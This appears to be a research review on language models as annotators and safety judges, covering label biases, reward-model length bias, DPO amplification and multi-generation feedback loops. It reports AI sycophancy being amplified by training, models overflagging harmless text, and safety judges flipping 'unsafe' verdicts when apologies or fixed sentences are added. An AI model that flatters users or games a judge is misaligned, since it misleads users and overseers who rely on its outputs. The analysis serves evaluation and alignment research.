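Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient, and Mistral and Qwen as overcorrecting. That fits Zephyr on offensive language and the other two on hate speech. But Mistral and Qwen missed a larger share of the offensive tweets than they falsely flagged of the inoffensive ones, so the direction of the error depends on the task as well as the model.

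These errors distort prevalence, the share of items with the harmful label. If the true share is $p$, the miss rate $m$ and the false alarm rate $f$, the annotator reports

$$\hat{p} = p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f$$

In the test set, 43% of the tweets were hateful. Mistral labeled 75.2% of the tweets as hateful and Qwen 70.6%, while Zephyr labeled exactly 43.0% because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out. A researcher who checked only the total would have thought Zephyr's labels were accurate. Whether these errors cancel out depends on how common hate speech is. Zephyr would label 26% of tweets as hateful if it had the same error rates on a collection in which 5% were.

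On abortion, all three models understated how many tweets took a side. The true share opposed to abortion was 67.5%, but Zephyr labeled only 27.9% as opposed and the other two models each labeled 43.9%. Much of the difference went to the label for no clear stance. Kotte calls this neutrality bias. It appeared with every prompt, although asking Mistral to reason first raised the share it labeled as opposed to 53.9%. The finding comes from 280 tweets on one topic, and none of the models is close to the best current ones.

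More recent models also make many false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared models with crowd workers on news comments. The crowd called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Haiku flagged about 65% of the comments that the crowd called toxic and 19% of the others, so the crowd agreed with only about one in five of its flags.

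The word "you" caused some of these false alarms. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with at least four. For individual crowd workers, the rate rose only from 6% to 10%. Changing "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion lowered Haiku's false-alarm rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. When Haiku labelled a sample of comments again, only 2.4% of its flags changed, so repeated runs would not have removed the bias.

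Two results count against the possibility that the crowd missed real hostility, which was plausible because insults often address someone directly. Haiku showed the same pattern on comments that no crowd worker had called toxic, and workers who could see the comment being answered found fewer toxic replies than workers who couldn't.

This bias can create a false trend. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling slightly. Haiku also gave "you" too much weight on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in conversations with chatbots, so the problem may be smaller for the labels used to train chat models.

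*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows how false alarms can inflate a result about chat models. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether a model's answers became less safe when the model had access to stored memories, and a person checked 855 pairs of answers. Among answers given with memories, Claude flagged 175 of the 177 unsafe ones but also 112 safe ones, so 61% of its flags were right. Adding memories raised the share of unsafe answers by 20 percentage points according to Claude's labels, but by only 11 according to the person's.

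### Does social desirability describe a model?

People understate their drug use in surveys and overstate how often they vote, because the honest answer might look bad. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. It depends on the respondent knowing the true answer and having a reason to hide it from someone, which is why people admit more on a web form than to an interviewer.

Kotte applies the term to models and defines it as a tendency to give "normatively preferred" answers rather than those most faithful to the text. By this account, a model might avoid a harmful label because the label is unpleasant, or overuse it to avoid seeming permissive. Because the account explains too few or too many flags equally well, error rates alone can't be evidence against it.

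Kotte's prompts are a better test of whether models adjust their answers to an audience. Kotte told the models in one prompt that they were being evaluated for alignment with human values, and in another that they were a deterministic classification function. Both prompts lowered the share of tweets labelled as hate speech in all three models, whereas they should have had opposite effects if the models were adjusting to an audience. Mistral's share fell from 75.2% to 70.0% with the first prompt and 67.8% with the second. On abortion, both prompts moved Mistral further from the true share and Qwen closer to it. These results give little support to the audience explanation, although a line in a prompt may not affect a model the way an interviewer affects a person.

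It is also unclear whether safety training causes these errors. Kotte warns against concluding that it does, because the three models differ in their original training, data and later tuning. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) did infer that alignment training had made models worse at detecting obvious racial slurs. That inference is hard to extend to newer models, which often flag too much.

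Comparing the same model at different stages of training is cleaner. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) did this for cultural knowledge and found that later stages added refusals on sensitive questions without making the remaining answers less accurate. This is closer to the human case, since the model seems to have knowledge that it doesn't express. But refusing a question is different from choosing the wrong label, and the remaining answers could also have stayed accurate because the model refused the questions it would have got wrong.

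A simpler explanation is that models start with their own definition of toxicity. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to explain toxicity in their own words and measured how closely each explanation matched the definitions behind six datasets. On a given dataset, models with a closer match tended to label more accurately (partial correlation 0.41). This explanation doesn't require the model to hide anything, but it doesn't show where the model's definition came from. All nine models had been trained to follow instructions, so the study couldn't separate the effects of limited ability from those of deliberate safety training.

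### Separating strict annotators from hateful comments

An annotator who happens to receive mild comments will flag few of them, however strict that annotator is. Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, deals with this problem. In an exam, it places the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students on the same scale, so that a good score on an easy paper doesn't count as much as the same score on a hard one. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a version of it to hate speech:

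$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator picks answer $k$, such as "strongly agree", instead of the next milder answer. On the right, $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta_i$ is how extreme the question is, $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's bar for calling something hateful, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach answer $k$. Suppose $\theta_n - \delta_i - \tau_k = 0.5$. Choosing between the two answers, an annotator with a bar of 0 picks the stronger one 62% of the time, and one with a bar of 1 picks it 38% of the time.

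The human scale comes from 11,143 people who rated 50,070 comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on this scale, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All nine had a lower threshold for flagging hate than the median person. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher threshold (a correlation of 0.52).

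The models' thresholds also varied by question. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech overall, but generally less ready than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the extreme questions more literally than people do. All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general threshold predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Correcting only for a model's overall strictness would leave these differences in place.

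Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to flag content. It also cut the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose an answer indicating more hate over the next milder one by nearly half.

On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the method also showed that their five possible answers didn't work as an ordered scale, because the estimated threshold for a stronger answer was sometimes lower than the threshold for a milder one. Human raters had trouble with some of these scales too, so the dataset's creators had already merged several of the answers.

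The models' extra flags aren't necessarily errors, since a written policy could set a bar below the median person's.

### An apology can change the verdict

Chat models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology is a clue that an answer is safe. A judge that relies on this clue can be wrong when a harmful answer also contains an apology. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from 2024 by showing them the same answer twice, once with an apology added at the start. The correct verdict was therefore a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by 97 percentage points in win rate. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus had almost no preference.

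Apologies had a smaller effect when the two answers were different, and so easier to tell apart. Adding them to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. The judges matched the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, but the judges with higher agreement weren't reliably harder to sway. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain apologies, a judge can score well by looking for apologies.

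In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with eight judges, including some newer models. They added fixed sentences around otherwise unchanged harmful replies. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but one addition made GPT-4o-mini reverse 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Taking the majority verdict of three runs reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate only to 18.2%, while a shorter rubric that told it to grade only the harmful content reduced the rate to 1.7%. The weakness therefore depends on the judge and prompt, and a developer can test for it cheaply before labelling begins.

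### Applying a written policy

A long safety policy is hard for people to apply thousands of times. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained simple rule-based models to imitate individual annotators of DICES-350, the conversation-safety dataset. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chat model's response, but the rules showed that some marked safe responses as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chat model changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly address.

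Clearer instructions can fix the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide what the policy should require. A model annotator can receive the whole policy with every item and doesn't get tired. If the policy changes, the developer can relabel everything. But a model's consistency can make an unclear rule or a flawed rubric harder to notice, and another model may apply the same rule differently. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

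Language models can disagree more about safety when the harm is less obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged the same responses. They agreed 92% of the time on requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, with an alpha of 0.60. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, a possible policy that the other judges didn't apply. As in Messing's safety experiment, the labels depended a lot on which model was the judge.

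Giving people and models the same guidelines seems to help them agree. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators followed guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's prompt, and their labels agreed with the model's at an average kappa of 0.64. Some of that agreement may come from the separate label for refusals, which are usually easy to recognise.

Writing the definition into the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the study by Casanova and colleagues, adding the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy by only about two points. Across their prompts, extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. Definitions did affect the labels, since those borrowed from other datasets shifted the share of flagged messages by −12 to +13 points. But the models' reported confidence was about the same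 with a wrong definition as with the right one, so a developer can't use it to detect a mistaken policy. One borrowed definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct one, which suggests that the human labels didn't always follow the written definition either.

### Who has to read the material

Labelling harmful content can be distressing. *CausalDetox* (2026) asked its human annotators to rate only 60 outputs, but still warned them about hate speech and advised them to take a break if they felt uncomfortable. *ToxiFrench*, whose training set has more than 52,000 messages, argues that models are often more consistent than people and aren't affected by fatigue or toxic content in the same way.

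How much a model reduces people's exposure to harmful content depends on what they still check. In the example with 10,000 items, people who reviewed every flag from the first annotator would read only 925 items but still see 450 of the 500 unsafe ones. Nearly half of what they read would be harmful, compared with one item in twenty without the model. If they checked a random sample of 500 items instead, they would see only about 25 unsafe ones, but about 450 false alarms would remain in the data.

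## What do the errors do to the trained model and its successors?

Wrong labels that nobody catches become training data. The harm they do depends mostly on whether they err in the same direction. Random errors only weaken the preferences a model learns, but training magnifies a consistent bias, which can carry over to the next model if the trained one helps produce its data.

### Random mistakes weaken a preference

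Suppose an annotator records the wrong winner for a share $\epsilon$ of labels, whatever the pair. If people prefer answer A with probability $p$, A wins in the data with probability

$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\epsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $\epsilon$ is 10%, every preference moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, which is why 90% became 82% in the earlier example of annotators who pressed the wrong button. If $\epsilon$ is below one half, the answer most people prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons.

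Reward models can tolerate a lot of random label noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones left accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench at 80.4%. Accuracy was still 72.2% with three quarters of the labels random, and fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when all the labels were random.

A developer who knows $\epsilon$ can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a version of the DPO loss (the quantity that training minimises) that does this:

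$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

$L(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary loss with the recorded winner first, and $L(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. On average over many labels, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flipped ones. The denominator is zero at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where the labels contain no information. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives the same kind of correction for reward models.

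This correction can make the estimate worse when the errors favor one kind of answer. In the earlier example, a model annotator matched people on 80 of 100 pairs and picked the longer answer in the 20 it missed. It chose the longer answer in 70% of all pairs, while people chose it in 50%. A developer who treated the misses as random would set $\epsilon$ to 20% and infer that people prefer the longer answer (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%, of the time.

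Real error rates also vary. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If the error rate varies only with difficulty and stays below one half, the answer most people prefer still wins most of the labels. If it depends on whether the preferred answer is the longer or the shorter one, the errors bias the labels towards one length. Suppose an annotator flips 10% of the labels that should go to the longer answer and 30% of those that should go to the shorter one. If 55% of people prefer the shorter answer in a pair, the longer one still receives 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3, or 57%, of the recorded labels. The majority preference is reversed even though both error rates are well below one half.

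### A lean becomes part of the reward

A lean towards length changes the Bradley-Terry model as follows, where $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the lean:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Grouping the terms for each answer shows what the reward model will learn:

$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) + \lambda\,\ell(y)$$

When the annotator favors longer responses, the reward model learns the true reward plus a bonus for length. It fits the annotator's labels well, so testing it on more labels from the same annotator doesn't reveal the bias.

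Training treats length like any other feature of an answer. A reward model typically ends in a weighted sum of features that the network has extracted from the text, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey for statisticians. Fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in these features between the two answers. If length helps predict the labels, it gets a weight, as accuracy does.

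The same thing happens with human labels when many annotators lean the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could shift what annotators reward. If most annotators shifted in the same direction, the shift would enter the reward. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but don't measure the effect.

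Not every reward model favors longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems. An older one, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Among those four, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute had the largest gap, at 81% for concise solutions and 56% for wordy ones. Subtracting a standard length penalty from every reward model's scores would therefore make some of the models worse.

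### Training multiplies a small lean

The chat model in training is usually called the policy. Under the standard objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat{r}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO aims at the same policy.

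Suppose the lean adds 0.2 to the reward for every extra 100 words. In a pair that people would split evenly, an answer 100 words longer then wins $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, of the labels. A check on a few hundred pairs could easily miss that. But the formula multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $\exp(0.2/\beta)$, about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The last column of the table shows how often the trained model would give the longer answer if it gave each equally often before training.

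| $\beta$ | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Longer answer given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

A low $\beta$ magnifies real differences in quality as much as it magnifies the length bonus, so the bonus matters most when the answers are close in quality. If the shorter answer's true reward is 0.5 higher, its net advantage is 0.3 and it wins by about 20 to 1. If its true reward is only 0.1 higher, the length bonus outweighs the difference and the longer answer wins by 2.7 to 1.

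The formula also shows why the two kinds of error need different remedies. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels shrinks small reward gaps by about a fifth, and the developer can restore the original policy for such gaps by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.08. Changing $\beta$ cannot remove a length bonus, because it scales the bonus and the reward for quality by the same factor.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training shifts any measurable trait $g$ of the answers, such as their length or whether they agree with the user. When training pressure is weak, the shift in the average is approximately

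$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, \hat{r})}{\beta}$$

The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward go together among the starting model's answers. Suppose the lengths of those answers have a standard deviation of 100 words and are unrelated to quality. A bonus of 0.002 per word then gives a covariance of 0.002 × 100², or 20, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the average answer grows by 200 words. This calculation is exact for any $\beta$ if the lengths are normally distributed. If the standard deviation were only 20 words, the average answer would grow by just 8 words, because a reward model can only shift a model towards answers that it already sometimes gives.

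In practice, training doesn't reach the ideal policy, and the reward model is more reliable on some answers than on others. It learns from the starting model's answers, so it has to extrapolate as training makes the model answer differently. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. A reward model trained on answers of up to 400 words may keep rewarding length at 600 words, although no annotator compared answers that long.

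### Agreement and length in trained models

Shapira and colleagues apply their analysis to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They measure annotators' preference for agreement as the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, light training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when this average is positive.

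Light training can reduce sycophancy even when the agreeing answer is the favourite in most pairs, because the effect depends on that answer's average log-odds of winning. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 55% chance of winning in 90% of pairs and a 5% chance in the other 10%. Its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.9, or about −0.1, so light training would reduce sycophancy. Stronger training can reverse this result if a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards.

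The researchers tested the second half of the chain, from reward to behaviour. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chat model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected one more likely to agree with the user on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the others. The experiment didn't trace these score differences back to particular labels.

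*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two chat models, one trained on GPT-4o's preferences and the other on the rule, later used for Olmo 3, that the larger model's answer is better. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers that were about 200 characters longer on average, which is only a sentence or two. This difference doesn't show how far GPT-4o departs from people, because the size rule may have its own length bias.

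Models can also learn to use more formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples of answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models before and after DPO on labels from a reward model. The answers became longer, with more bold type and more paragraphs. They changed much less when the labels came from a corrected reward model. These are selected examples, so they don't show the average size of the effect.

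DPO may add to the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that its updates encourage wordiness when the chosen answers are usually longer, even if the annotators chose them for other reasons. Some variants of DPO divide an answer's log-probability by its length to counter this.

### Do models trained on AI labels turn out worse?

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then used each to train a chat model. For summaries, human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels in 50% of comparisons. For helpful conversation, they preferred it in 52%, which isn't significantly different from 50%. Raters also preferred both models to the starting model at similar rates. For summaries, the rates were 71% with AI labels and 73% with human labels, and for conversation they were 63%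 and 64%.

The two sets of labels could contain different errors and still produce equal win rates. A model that wins 60% of comparisons on half the prompts and 40% on the other half wins 50% overall. Errors that both sets share would also have little effect on the comparison. Both models wrote longer answers than the starting model, and the raters too may have preferred longer answers. Lee and colleagues adjusted for length afterwards, and both models still beat the starting model.

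On the third task, raters called 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either. They judged each answer separately, and only for harm. A model that refused every request could score close to 100%, so the AI labels could have led to the higher score by being stricter, without being more accurate. Many newer models do call answers harmful more readily than people do, but that doesn't show how PaLM 2 behaved.

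Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined then-popular recipes in which a chat model first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised the model's win rate by more than 10 points, but imitating GPT-4's answers from the start worked as well or better. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing a weak teacher with a strong one.

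That study had no human labels. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and also did the final evaluation, with the same prompt, so the win rates measure how well each model matches GPT-4's preferences. If GPT-4 rates lists more highly, a chat model that learned to write lists from GPT-4's labels scores higher on GPT-4's test. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 could gain the same advantage, so this doesn't clearly favour either method.

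More recent comparisons suggest that training on uncorrected AI labels produces worse models. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started with labels from a language model and had people relabel the pairs most likely to be wrong, using 6% to 7% of the human labels that a full human dataset would need. Chat models trained on the resulting dataset did better than models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on human labels.

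The second result is odd, because human labels were the standard the method was meant to reach. The method may have removed some careless human choices. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the final judge, and it may have similar preferences to the model that supplied most of the labels. The method also looks for labels that conflict with the main pattern in the data, so a consistent bias is hard to detect because it is part of that pattern.

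Xia and colleagues tested ways of combining many AI labels with fewer clean ones on movie-review sentiment, summaries and conversation. Training methods that corrected for errors in the AI labels did better than simply mixing the two sets, and came close to training on all the available clean labels. Mixing did worse partly because a few human labels barely reduce a large bias. If 1,000 unbiased human labels are added to 99,000 model labels with a bias of 10 percentage points, the combined bias is still 9.9 points. For some of these tasks the clean labels also came from a model, so the results show that correction can recover the chosen standard, whether or not that standard is human.

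Lee and colleagues also mixed human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone. Of these comparisons, only theirs had people judge models trained on each kind of label. It used models from 2023, which leaves open how today's annotators would do in the same test.

### When one model's bias reaches the next

Suppose the labels for one generation of models lean towards length by $b_t$ percentage points. The next generation's labels retain a share $a$ of that lean and add a new lean $c$ of their own:

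$$b_{t+1} = a\,b_t + c$$

If $a$ is below 1, the lean settles at $c/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, that is 10 points, ten times the lean that each generation adds. If unbiased human labels make up 20% of each generation's data, and the lean of the mixture is a weighted average of the two sources, the rule becomes $b_{t+1} = 0.8(0.9\,b_t + 1)$ and the lean settles at 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9 points.

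| Generation | $a=0.9$, model labels only | $a=0.9$, 20% human | $a=1.1$, model labels only | $a=1.1$, 20% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 57.3 | 6.1 |
| Settles at | 10 | 2.9 | never | 6.7 |

If each generation exaggerates the lean it inherits ($a = 1.1$), the lean keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it. Human labels matter even more in this case, because a share of just over 9% is enough to make the lean level off. They help less if people lean the same way as the model: with a human lean of 2 points, the earlier figure of 2.9 rises to 4.3.

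The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $a$ and $c$ for a commercial chat model. They are useful for asking how much bias survives from one generation to the next, which may depend on how the bias is passed on.

### A model that labels for its successors

Errors reach a model most directly when it judges the answers that train it or its successor, as DeepSeek's model does. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes an early version by Yuan and colleagues, usually called self-rewarding training. The model scores its own answers, the developer turns the scores into preference pairs, and DPO on these pairs produces a new model that repeats the process.

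One round of training on a model's own scores can improve it. Lee and colleagues used a model to score answers from 1 to 10 while an identical copy trained on those scores. People preferred the trained copy's replies to the original's in 66% of comparisons on helpful conversation. A model can evidently recognise good answers more reliably than it can write them.

Repeating the process can also strengthen the judge's biases. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on their own output became more fluent but also favored their own writing more. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that repeated training can amplify flaws in the original feedback. The experimental evidence for this loop does not show how large the effect is in a leading lab's training.

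### Answers from a model that earlier labels shaped

Even if each round uses a new annotator, the answers being compared may come from a model already trained on earlier labels. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), by Ferbach and colleagues, analyses a simple case in which users of an image generator keep their favourite of several versions of a picture, and the next generator trains only on the pictures they kept. The paper proves that repeating this maximises the reward behind the users' choices, although the generator is never trained on that reward directly.

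The same mathematics applies to a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers. When users choose among many candidates, each round multiplies an answer's probability by roughly $\exp(r)$. A length bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.22 in one round and by 7.4 in ten. A single round of ordinary training with $\beta$ at 0.1 has the same effect as those ten rounds. When users choose between only two candidates, reaching that effect takes about twenty rounds.

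The rise in the odds also depends on which model the penalty is measured from. If it is the original model in every round, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and stay there. If each round starts from the latest model and the penalty is measured from that model, the odds have risen by a factor of 7.4 after one round, 55 after two and about 400 after three.

Experiments by Roe and colleagues fit this pattern. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical tone, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When the models simply imitated that output, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of experiments, which used documents instead of chat replies, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in training. In one case, the trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished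 when the number of examples was 26.

DPO gave a different result. Each round treated the latest model's reply as preferred and the original model's reply as rejected. When training continued from the latest model, the trait often grew until it reached an extreme. When each round started again from the original model, the trait mostly stopped growing, even though the preferred replies still came from the latest model. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO a developer runs with each continuing from the previous round's model.

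These experiments used no annotators. A rule always chose the newest reply, so the results show what happens if preferences always favour the latest model, but not that people's or judges' preferences do. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait using only 12 questions, and the datasets were small. The evidence for length is closer to ordinary practice. Ren and colleagues (2024), cited by Roe and colleagues, argued that repeated training amplifies a model's initial biases and confirmed this for length using DPO on the model's own answers.

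### Models that change what people write and prefer

The third route is through human annotators. If they read a lot of model-written text, they may start to write like it or expect it, and their labels would then reflect the models' habits. Crowd workers who use chatbots to do their labeling pass on those habits more directly.

There is evidence for the first step. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which writing with a language model changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text, and others in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments in which people worked with a biased model. Their choices matched the model's racial preferences almost exactly when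 the bias was moderate, and they resisted only when it was extreme.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such decisions feed back into text and feedback data, making each generation of models more biased than the last. They cite studies in which newer models showed stronger biases on some tests. But newer models also differ in size, data and training methods, so their stronger biases aren't evidence that bias was passed on through people. The claim that changes in people alter the labels they give, and that those labels then alter the model, is so far only an argument.

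Wei and colleagues analyse what would happen if the whole loop existed. In their analysis, users pick the outputs closest to their taste, the next model trains on those picks, and the users' taste moves part of the way towards the new model's average output. If the training data contain nothing else, any kind of output with a large enough initial advantage eventually displaces the others, and the users' taste settles on it too. Enough fixed outside data, such as human-written text, prevents this, and the system then always ends in the same mixed state, wherever it started.

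Under the bound used in the proof, the system is guaranteed to settle only if more than five sixths of the training data come from outside, or more than 99% when users choose as sharply as in the standard Bradley-Terry model. It might well settle with much less outside data. Wei and colleagues confirmed the predicted behaviour with small image generators and GPT-2, but the mathematical model assumes the drift in taste, and such experiments can't show that real users' tastes drift this way.

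### Why model collapse is a different process

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on text or images from earlier models. It doesn't require annotators or preferences, because a random sample of a model's output can miss rare kinds of text even if everyone likes them. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are in verse, and the next model learns from a random sample of 100. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the sample contains no verse, and the next model may then never write any.

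A larger sample of 1,000 answers reduces the chance of losing all the verse to about 1 in 23,000. But a larger sample does not correct bias. If annotators slightly prefer prose, it makes the shift away from verse more certain. Collapse starts largely from random error, which accumulates because each model inherits the previous model's losses, while the loops described above pass on a systematic error.

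Bias can grow over rounds of training even when the model does not collapse. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), researchers flipped the preference labels on 20% of image pairs, chosen to steer an image generator away from what users wanted. Over repeated rounds, the mix of subjects in the images changed, but their quality did not fall significantly. A survey of self-improvement reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) saw political bias grow from round to round even when they controlled for collapse.

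Collapse and the drift seen with flipped labels share only some remedies. Roe and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing real data with generated data prevented collapse. In the experiment with flipped labels, however, adding a limited amount of real data did not stop the drift.

Collapse can make a growing bias easier to notice. When traits grew under imitation in Roe and colleagues' experiments, the text usually became incoherent too. One model that had learned superstitious optimism ended up writing little except lucky emojis. Models trained with repeated DPO stayed largely coherent while the trait grew, although their sentences became much shorter. A developer who checked only for garbled text would probably miss the change.

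## Does it help to have people check the model's labels?

The most direct way to keep a model's errors out of the training data is to have a person check each label first. In pre-labelling, also called pre-annotation, the person sees the model's suggestion next to the item and accepts or corrects it. Survey offices use a similar procedure called dependent verification, in which one coder assigns a category to an open answer, such as a job description, and a second coder who can see that category checks it. The risk is that the second coder accepts the first one's choice even when it is wrong. Panel surveys run the same risk when an interviewer reads out last year's answer and asks whether it still holds.

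Checking can also add errors, because people sometimes change a label that was right. If the model is wrong on a share $e$ of pairs, and a checker fixes a share $c$ of the wrong labels but spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, the error rate afterwards is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Suppose a checker fixes half of the wrong labels and spoils a tenth of the right ones. If the model is wrong on 40% of pairs, checking lowers the error rate to 26%. If it is wrong on only 10%, checking raises the rate to 14%.

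### Checking figures in company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on this with 2,784 American crowd workers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure for one year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. Experts had already established the right answers. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control which ones were wrong and how.

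The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored participants' answers on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

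Participants who had to type in a correction missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for those who only had to reject. Extra work seems to make people accept more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, which does more harm when the model is often wrong. The bonus and the quality of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference.

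Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that affect performance, such as how carefully they read.

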